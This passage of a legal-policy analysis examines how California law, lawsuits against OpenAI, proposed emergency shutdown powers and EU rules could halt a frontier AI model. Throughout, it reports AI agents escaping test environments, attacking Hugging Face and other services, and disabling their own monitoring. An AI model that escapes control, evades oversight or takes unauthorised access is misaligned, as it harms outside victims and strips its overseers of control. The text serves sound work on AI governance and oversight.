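California's courts recognise a version of this argument. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use unfair competition law against conduct that the Legislature has specifically permitted. But the court distinguished between permitting an activity and merely failing to forbid it. No provision of SB 53 permits a company to run a model it cannot control, and dropping the shutdown clauses did not give developers immunity under other laws.

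SB 53 bars cities and counties from enforcing ordinances adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore can't write its own shutdown law. Its city attorney and district attorney could still sue under the state's general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance.

#### Unfair competition

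California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A court that finds a violation can order the business to stop the practice. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, and only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and the court explained in *Cel-Tech* that it does so by "borrowing" violations of other laws and making them separate grounds for suit. A business's breach of SB 53 should qualify, because nothing in SB 53 rules this out. The Attorney General could then seek an injunction, which SB 53 itself does not provide.

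OpenAI or another defendant would point out that SB 53 reserves its penalty for a suit "brought only by the Attorney General". This objection is weak when the Attorney General sues and somewhat stronger against a private plaintiff, since "only" suggests that the Legislature wanted a single enforcer. But the restriction covers the civil penalty, and an injunction is a different remedy. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers bring an unfair competition claim based on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute directly. A private claim based on SB 53 has at least a reasonable chance of surviving.

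The injunction could require only what the underlying duty requires. If a company had failed to report an incident, the court could order it to send the report, but that order would not restrict the model. If the company had released a model that its framework said it would not deploy, the court could order it to withdraw the model. For the agents on the rented server, the court could enforce a promise to "immediately shut down every copy" by ordering the company to do so, but it would have very little to enforce if the company had promised only to take appropriate action.

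Where a firm promise exists, borrowing under the Unfair Competition Law would make SB 53 considerably stronger. A company that can easily afford a $1 million penalty would find it much harder to defy an injunction, because a judge can hold the people responsible in contempt of court and fine or jail them. Borrowing would also cover the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's civil penalty leaves out. If they failed to report an incident, they could face an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

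A "fraudulent" practice is one likely to deceive the public, even if no one intended to deceive. This ground suits a case against a company that advertises secure testing and does not provide it, but it is an awkward basis for halting a model because the company can end the deception by withdrawing its promise instead of keeping it. A developer that admitted on its website that its test environments leaked would no longer be deceiving anyone, even if agents continued to escape from them.

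California courts have used several tests for an "unfair" practice. Some courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the Legislature has declared in a statute. SB 53's finding on "due care" could be useful under the second test because it is fairly good evidence of such a policy.

#### Public nuisance

Typical examples of a public nuisance are a factory whose fumes drift over a town and a store of explosives beside a school. California's Civil Code covers interference with health, comfort or the use of property when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, which generally means that the harm outweighs the activity's social value. An official who proves a nuisance can ask the court to order its abatement, which requires whoever is responsible to remove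 the danger.

A nuisance claim can apply to a running model more directly than a claim based on SB 53, because it doesn't depend on a promise in a framework and the plaintiff need not prove a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If several hundred agents were breaking into hospitals' computers, an order to abate the nuisance would presumably require the developer to stop them. The claim would be much harder to win if a model had escaped but had not harmed or seriously threatened anyone.

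| Legal route | Who can use it | What it can achieve | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's civil penalty | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| SB 53's whistleblower clause | Employee who suffers retaliation | An order protecting the employee | No |
| Penalties in New York's act | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements | Payment | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | An order to end the practice, and restitution; penalties for public prosecutors only | Yes, if running, testing or releasing the model is the unlawful or unfair practice |
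| California's public nuisance law | Authorised officials, and private plaintiffs with a special injury | An order to remove the danger | Yes, if the model's operation is the nuisance |

A court can issue an order before trial on either general claim. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. In an emergency, the court can act within about a day. But a developer would fight a request to shut down its most valuable model, and the judge would have to rule on technical evidence that few people outside the company can check.

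### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters, it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks by AI agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

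In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards in its experiments. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. In the nuisance claim, according to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's value to society.

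The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, restitution, and surrender of any profits from the practices. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties against the two defendants would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated largely by counting individual brochures and other communications.

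#### What the orders would stop

Bonta told reporters that the order should also make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, Reuters reports. He is not asking for the company to shut down, and his reported requests do not include withdrawing any model from customers. An injunction has to be specific enough for the defendant to know how to obey it, so the judge would need more concrete terms than "safely." The order might bar OpenAI from running cyberattack tests with safeguards off unless the test environment has no internet connection. It might also require staff to watch each run and end it if an agent gets out.

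Terms like these would include several requirements that SB 53 leaves out. A ban on testing without proper isolation would halt some tests until OpenAI isolated them properly. A rule on ending runs would be a duty to halt, and OpenAI would in practice need a shutdown capability to comply. The terms would bind only OpenAI, and only if the state won or the company settled. Detailed technical terms seem more likely to come from a settlement, since judges rarely want to design a laboratory's procedures.

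#### The 80 incidents

According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control but allegedly admitted more than 80 to investigators. The two counts may use different definitions, and a loss of control in a test can be trivial. Still, the counts would give the state a fairly good reply if OpenAI called the July attack a freak event that it had since dealt with.

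Bonta's office obtained the larger figure through its own investigation, not through SB 53's reporting rules, which may not have covered any of these incidents. It served a subpoena in that investigation on 30 September.

Even a subpoena does not guarantee answers. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* also reports an accusation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the first allegation is accurate, the state still lacked basic facts four months after the attack, which would make it harder to seek an urgent order.

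#### Does the case rely on SB 53?

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on abating public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still be relying on SB 53, because a plaintiff can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of another statute without listing that statute in the caption. The reported penalty of $2,500 per violation is better evidence. It comes from the Unfair Competition Law, so the state does not appear to be suing for SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million.

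The state's reported case does not depend on SB 53 either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office accused the company of breaking a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and neither ground requires a breach of another statute. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published before the attack, the same facts could support a claim that the company broke SB 53. Even if they don't, the allegation helps to show that the company's public assurances were misleading.

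Bonta would have good reasons not to rely mainly on SB 53. A Cal OES official told legislators in August that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, which would weaken a claim that OpenAI should have reported it. A claim about the framework would depend on vague phrases such as "if necessary". The general statutes let the state argue about the danger itself without first proving that it was catastrophic in SB 53's sense.

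#### OpenAI's answer and the difficulties in the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

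The comparison with other laboratories is not a defence in itself, but it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. The improvements since July are more useful to the company, because courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, and a defendant that has fixed a problem can argue that there is nothing left to order. The state would respond by citing the later incidents, including OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

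Nuisance law also requires harm to a considerable number of people, and the damage from the July attack was fairly limited. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. The state therefore relies on the risk of future harm, alleging that another escape could endanger any product or service that depends on computers or the internet. That is probably true, but a judge may hesitate to find a nuisance when the danger is so widely spread and there has been so little measurable damage so far.

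Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional subjects. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment that made former sellers of lead paint pay for its removal from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it did not think nuisance law covered the marketing of lawful products. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users and asked for the abatement of a public nuisance, which The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls "an unusual legal approach".

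California's claim fits nuisance law better than Florida's. Florida complains about a product that people choose to use, whereas California complains about an activity on OpenAI's own premises that allegedly affected strangers, which looks much more like a factory giving off fumes. But these are still allegations, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

### The request to freeze more capable models

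Four nonprofit groups filed suit in the same court four days before the state did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The groups want an order barring these companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

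This would be a far broader stop order than anything the state is reported to want, since it would cover training as well as release. But it would let companies keep running agents on models they already had, unless the agents were doing the forbidden research, even though existing models attacked Hugging Face.

The groups' legal theory relies partly on the subject SB 53 covers, but not on a breach of the act. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports their argument that the companies are violating California's public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, as well as its policies against public nuisances and unauthorised computer access. They also cite a California law that prevents an AI developer from defending itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Even without that defence available to the companies, the plaintiffs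 would still have to prove wrongdoing.

The groups first have to show that they have the right to sue. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threatened harms. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement of lost money or property by spending its resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit.

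The remedy is the greater obstacle. A judge would have to define "more capable" for models that may improve at programming but not at biology, and then supervise research at five rival companies. California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to decide complicated questions of economic policy, and they could well decline a request to freeze an entire industry's progress. SB 53 makes such an order even harder to obtain, because the Legislature evidently wanted safer frontier models but pursued that policy with an act that allows companies to keep building them.

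### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may be able to halt the release of an OpenAI model without going to court. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. SHOOTonline explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had oversight of the change because OpenAI operates from California and is incorporated in Delaware. Both let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after the company agreed to conditions, which reportedly give the committee this power.

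In some ways this is better than a lawsuit. The committee can act on the day it learns of a problem, without having to prove a nuisance or a breach of any framework. Its members can presumably also see evidence that an outside official would need months to obtain.

The committee can halt a release, but this condition doesn't require it to. If the committee reviews a dangerous model and lets the release proceed, OpenAI has not broken its promise to let the committee decide. The two attorneys general could object if the company abolished the committee or ignored its decision, but they couldn't use this condition to make the committee block a release. A statutory duty would require the company to stop under specified conditions, and a court could check whether it had.

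The agreements also bind only OpenAI. The attorneys general could obtain them because a charity needed their cooperation to change its structure, and they have no such leverage over Google or Meta. A statute would apply to every developer above its threshold. Changing it would take a public vote of the legislature, whereas the parties to an agreement can generally renegotiate it among themselves.

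Finally, the reported power concerns releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet during an internal test, without being released. The committee could have blocked their release to customers afterwards, but this power would not have let it end the test.

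## The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown

California may soon consider a law that would let officials stop a dangerous model immediately, without first getting a court order. The idea comes from a report that Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2026 and released in November. The report is only a recommendation, but a law based on it would add two of the four kinds of halting that the current acts lack: a shutdown capability and a stop order.

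### From the executive order to the report

Newsom commissioned the work through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. He told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts, and to advise him by 16 November whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- large developers would host independent auditors in their laboratories;
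- independent bodies would verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- frontier models would have a "kill switch", and an independent body would keep checking that it worked;
- the definition of a critical safety incident would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones.

The kill switch had been in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm about what AI might do.

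The executive order places no duty on any developer. Its kill switch clause concerns only whether a switch should exist, not who could decide to use it. The agency addressed the second question in its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November and released two days later. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

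Legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, so no bill contained the recommendation at the start of the month. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". But an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. Newsom had suggested a special session, which could produce a law sooner.

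### How a shutdown order would work

Developers would have to write protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models well before any emergency, and an outside body would verify the protocols. CalMatters adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. This requirement is useful because a switch that works on the company's own servers can still fail to stop a copy that agents have started elsewhere.

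Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays reporting by Anadolu Agency. The loss-of-control criterion could make this power much wider than SB 53's reporting duty. For example, a model that had escaped into a hospital's network could meet that criterion before it hurt anyone.

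CalMatters describes the power more narrowly, as one to use when a company refuses to contain its system. If a statute made refusal a condition, officials would have to ask the company first, and they might have no power over a company that was trying but failing to contain its agents. It would be better to make a request the normal first step and let officials skip it when there is no time.

Both accounts give the power to state officials without naming an office. Cal OES is an obvious candidate because it already receives the incident reports, but it would need people who can judge technical evidence about AI at short notice. The Attorney General has experienced litigators, but he is already suing OpenAI, and the company would probably call any order from him a litigation tactic. Voters can hold a governor responsible, but one with national ambitions may be tempted to use the power for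 publicity.

An order would take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer obtained a temporary injunction. In the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, the company can continue until the state persuades a judge to stop it.

The US Constitution probably allows emergency shutdown orders. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let officials close a mine without a prior hearing if it put the public in imminent danger. The mine's operator could obtain a prompt review afterwards, and a California statute would need to give developers a similar review.

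Officials could use only the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. If the hypothetical company's agents escaped from a test and started running on a rented server, officials might order the company to cancel the agents' passwords and cut off their computing power, but they would have no reason to make it withdraw the older model it sells to customers. They would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

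Officials can order a shutdown in time only if they learn of the danger in time. The report therefore recommends more reporting of safety incidents, and a deadline of 48 hours for critical ones instead of 15 days. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on 20 July. If the 48 hours had started then, a report would have been due on 22 July, 13 days earlier than under SB 53's deadline. But Hugging Face had already ended the attack itself, so a shutdown order would still have come too late to stop it.

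A broader definition of reportable incidents might have helped more. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and if it had been required to report smaller escapes, officials could have asked about its test environments weeks before the attack. They probably could not have ordered a shutdown at that stage, since a minor escape is hardly compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe.

### Which kinds of halting the report would add

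| Recommendation | Kind of halting | What a bill would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified shutdown protocols and a demonstration that they work | Shutdown capability | Whether the developer must use them before an official orders it to |
| Emergency shutdown authority | Stop order | Which office acts, and on what evidence |
| State safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment | Possibly a bar on deployment | Whether a company may release a model that fails |
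| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | A limit on development and internal use, which could work like a bar or a stop order | Where the cap lies and how anyone would measure it |
| 48-hour reports on a wider range of incidents | None | Which losses of control count |

In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap on it could restrict what a company does with an unreleased model even when there is no emergency. The report also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Without that information, officials would have trouble telling whether a company had exceeded the cap.

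The recommendations contain no clear duty to halt. Suppose the law required the company in the example to have a tested switch, and its managers chose to leave the agents running until morning. They would be breaking the law only if they had received an order or if the verified protocol required them to act sooner. A bill could create a clear duty by requiring each protocol to state when the developer will shut a model down, and by requiring the developer to follow it. Otherwise, the state could have the agents stopped only after somebody had reported the escape to it.

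### What the report implies about present law

The Governor's announcement calls the emergency shutdown authority "new", and UA.News reports that California can't currently shut down models in the way the report proposes. The agency consulted Cal OES, among others. This suggests that the officials who work with the act don't think it already lets them order a shutdown.

A court would give the report limited weight, because it came a year after the Legislature passed SB 53 and because officials sometimes recommend a new power just to settle doubt about an existing one. But the report is consistent with the text of the act, which doesn't mention shutdowns or give Cal OES the power to order one.

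California already has emergency powers that it could try to use in a catastrophe. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), which advises the Legislature, describes the Governor's existing statutory authority to respond to emergencies as broad. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor who proclaims a state of emergency can use the state's general power to protect public safety in the affected area, and can commandeer private property. If runaway agents were disabling hospitals, a governor could try to order their developer to stop them, and few judges would want to block that order during the emergency. But nobody has tested these powers on an AI developer, and they don't require the developer to have built a shutdown mechanism beforehand.

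California agencies also have an emergency procedure for their own cases. Under the *California Code, Government Code* (FindLaw), an agency facing an immediate danger may take only the action necessary to avoid it. The relief must be temporary, and a court can review it. *Emergency Decisions in Administrative Adjudications* (Micheli, 2024) explains that the agency must first have adopted a regulation that provides for such decisions. Cal OES could hardly use the procedure to shut down a model, because SB 53 gives it no authority over how companies run their models. Still, the procedure shows that the safeguards in the November report are fairly conventional, even though their subject is new.

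### Four hard cases

#### A model whose weights are public

An order to the developer would stop the copies the developer runs and might require it to take down its download page, but copies other people had already downloaded would keep working.

Officials could do more by directing shutdown orders at the suppliers of computing power. TechRound describes a proposed UK amendment that would require data centre operators to have systems that can carry out a government shutdown order. Operators would take part in emergency exercises, receive notice of an order where possible, and be able to challenge it in the High Court. SB 1047 would have imposed a comparable duty on operators of large computing clusters.

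California could adopt a rule like this for data centres on its own territory. A user could still move the model to a server in another country, or run it on a desktop computer if it is small enough. A stop order can therefore slow the harm from published weights, stolen weights or an escaped copy whose location nobody knows, but it probably can't end it.

#### A model that hospitals depend on

Suppose forty hospitals use a model to schedule operations, and copies of the same model start attacking a power company. If blocking the model's access to outside networks would end the attack, the least-restrictive-measure rule would prevent officials from shutting the model down completely.

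As UA.News describes it, the rule requires officials to choose the mildest measure that removes the threat. If only a complete shutdown would work, the rule would permit one even if cancelled operations were likely to hurt more people than the attack. A statute should also require officials to weigh the harm a measure would cause against the harm it would prevent.

Much of the harm is avoidable if hospitals and utilities can fall back on an older model or on paper. Officials could also stage an order, for example by stopping the company's internal copies at once and giving hospitals two hours to switch. These arrangements need practice, because hospital staff who first try a paper system during a shutdown probably won't know where the forms are.

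#### A mistaken order

Officials will sometimes order a shutdown by mistake, and the cost of those mistakes will vary widely. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's reported rate in July, would lose about $180 million in a day without any sales. An order against one unreleased model would cost far less, since customers aren't paying for it.

A bill would have to settle whether the state compensates developers for mistaken shutdown orders. American courts have often refused compensation when officials closed or even destroyed property in a genuine emergency, so developers would probably need a clause in the bill to be paid. Officials might hesitate to act when they should if the state had to pay in full, but they would have less reason to check their evidence if it never had to pay. One compromise would be to pay only when officials had no reasonable grounds for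 the order.

#### A developer that disputes the evidence

The developer usually holds the best evidence, including the logs of what its agents did. It might insist that an apparent attack was a simulation, and officials could struggle to tell whether that was true. California has already had trouble getting information from OpenAI by subpoena, if the allegations in its lawsuit are correct.

The report proposes licensing independent verifiers, giving them access to the models and requiring them to pass unredacted findings to the state. Officials would then have a second account of the facts, though it may not be fully independent while developers choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The report suggests that the state consider assigning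 evaluations to auditors itself.

A judge would still have to decide how closely to examine the officials' conclusion. "Compelling evidence" sounds like a high standard, and on the first night officials may have little more than one engineer's account and a page of network records. The law could let an order stand for a few days if officials had reasonable grounds, and require compelling evidence before a court extended it. Officials could then act at first on less evidence than the reported proposal requires, but a long shutdown would be harder to justify.

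### Arguments for and against the power

Supporters mainly argue that a government should settle its powers before it needs them. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article by a university student, objects that although companies in California must report AI catastrophes, no government body has the power to act on the reports. This overlooks the courts and the Governor's emergency powers, although neither was designed for this purpose. The article argues more convincingly that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were designed for ongoing oversight, not for a crisis, and that a shutdown shouldn't have to wait for weeks of debate in Congress. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next major incident, along with mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate.

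Anthropic has responded favorably to the report but has not endorsed all of it. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the progress on matters such as independent evaluation, which a developer can welcome much more easily than a shutdown order.

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a real AI emergency might require a governor to act. But it warns that many state emergency laws define a disaster so broadly that a governor could use them to make sweeping changes to the industry. It calls for an objective trigger and limits on the scope and duration of the powers. Public anxiety or a laboratory's unverified warning would not be enough to invoke them. The paper cites the Covid-19 pandemic, after which Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the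 legislature extended them.

These are good criticisms of vague powers, and they partly support a specific statute. Without one, a governor facing an AI disaster would have to rely on the laws that Cato considers too broad. California's proposal already limits the scope of an order through the least-restrictive-measure rule. It limits duration less, since an order that lasts until "the imminent danger has passed" can last a long time if the same officials decide when that is. A fixed time limit that only a court could extend would solve this. The trigger also needs a clearer definition, because people could disagree for months about what counts as a "serious risk" of losing control.

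Other opponents object to the whole approach. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency*, a reply to Senator Bernie Sanders's 2 December speech, argues that government approval of technology would eliminate the best outcomes as well as the worst. It also warns that calling the present situation an emergency could make people less willing to believe in a real one. The point about lost benefits applies to licensing every new model or to the proposed cap on self-improvement, but much less to stopping a particular group of agents in the middle of an attack, since society loses little when they stop.

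AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments should invest in making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release, because harm from misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and stronger defences can reduce it without controls on the technology. Better defences would help when a model's weights are public and no order can recall them. Defences also worked in July, when Hugging Face shut out the attackers unaided. But the paper mainly addresses people misusing AI and restrictions on release, and a developer can switch off its own agents far more quickly than every potential victim can improve its security.

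The power could also discourage reporting. If an incident report can lead to a shutdown, a company has one more reason to decide that an incident doesn't have to be reported. A bill could reduce this temptation by protecting companies that report early and contain the problem themselves, and by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw models

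The European Union already has a version of this power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

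The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Before it requests a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. This process suits a model that has been on sale for months with inadequate safeguards, but is poorly suited to an attack that lasts 60 hours.

The European power also applies mostly to models on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would be difficult to use Article 93 against an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. California's proposal would be stronger in both respects, because its orders would take effect immediately and would not depend on a release, but the European power is already law.

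### Shutdown powers in Washington

No comparable federal power is in force. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and gives no official the power to order a shutdown, though an auditor or committee might persuade a company to stop a model.

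Two bills before Congress would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown only when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act is closer to California's proposal because it would let them act on an imminent risk, before the harm occurs. Supporters will have to reintroduce either bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

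The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He sees some signs, though he says they are unclear, that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting have support in both parties. If every Democrat voted for a bill, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans.

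#### Could federal law displace a state order?

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the Trump administration's December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy and its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, but neither is a statute, so neither could override a California stop order.

The administration could sue and argue that the order unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, since shutting down a model in San Francisco also shuts it down for customers in Texas. This argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

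Congress could displace the power by statute, depending on the wording. The original FRONTIER Act's bar on new state transparency, audit and reporting duties would probably cover verified shutdown protocols and 48-hour reports, but would not clearly cover a stop order. California might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the information it would need to use that power well.

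A broader statute could reserve the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, which would also preempt the stop order. Lawsuits for public nuisance or unfair competition might survive, depending partly on how Congress treated laws that apply to everyone, which LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* discusses. If Congress exempted such laws, California would lose the stop order but could still bring these slower lawsuits. LawAI noted before the elections that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a preemption statute through the normal process, and they will need more in the new Senate.

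A state shutdown order could also conflict with federal law without a general preemption clause. If a valid federal order required a company to keep a model running for the armed forces, the company could not obey both governments, and the federal order would prevail. The case is harder if a federal official has examined the same incident and chosen a milder restriction. The developer would argue that a full shutdown by California frustrates the federal decision, while California would reply that Congress set only a minimum. A clause preserving stricter state orders would settle the question, and Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is an obvious place for it.

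## Whether disclosing risk management counts as operator oversight

Under current law, an outsider who wants to stop a frontier model needs a court or a governor's emergency powers. Supporters of the transparency acts can fairly reply that a law may bring a model under control without ordering anyone to halt it. A developer may well supervise its models better if it must write down how it manages risk and do what it has written, and if it can be penalized for false statements. Whether the acts require oversight or only encourage it depends first on what "oversight" means.

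### Three meanings of oversight

Oversight sometimes means that people can contest decisions about them. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can require a human to review their case, and can challenge the result. This could apply when a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The right would be of little use against AI agents that have escaped from a laboratory, because they have usually made no decision about the person affected.

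Staff in a power station's control room provide operator oversight when they watch the gauges and reduce output if a pump fails.

In public supervision, officials or citizens monitor the company rather than the AI system. A bank examiner, for example, reviews a bank's books and can order it to hold more capital, but does not monitor trades as they happen.

The transparency acts mostly provide public supervision, which is weaker than that of bank examiners because Cal OES cannot give orders. California can have this kind of oversight of frontier AI even when nobody is monitoring the agents. But SB 53 refers to operator oversight when it requires developers to address models "circumventing oversight mechanisms", because an agent that disables its monitoring has evaded its operators, not the state.

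### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The clearest legal statement of operator oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. To the extent appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
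- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 requires a stop button but does not require anyone to press it. Article 26 partly fills that gap. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used according to its instructions, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

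Neither article applies yet, and both cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. If a supplier builds a hospital triage system on a frontier model, Article 14 covers the triage system but not the model developer's own tests of an unreleased successor.

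The EU regulates the most powerful general-purpose models under a separate rule, Article 55, which resembles SB 53 more closely. It requires providers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

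### Four conditions for operator oversight

Articles 14 and 26 suggest a test that can also be applied to American law. Under this test, operator oversight requires timely knowledge, authority to intervene, working means of doing so, and an obligation to use them.

In the earlier example, an engineer notices at two in the morning that her company's agents have escaped to a rented server. She has timely knowledge if stopping them can still prevent harm. She has authority if she can end the run without waiting for approval from a vice-president or the legal department. She has working means if her switch can stop agents on the rented server. She has an obligation if the law or a binding company rule requires her to use it.

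A careful company can meet the first three conditions without any law, and its oversight would be real. The obligation matters for judging a statute because, without it, managers can end the oversight whenever they want.

| Condition | Developer | State | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
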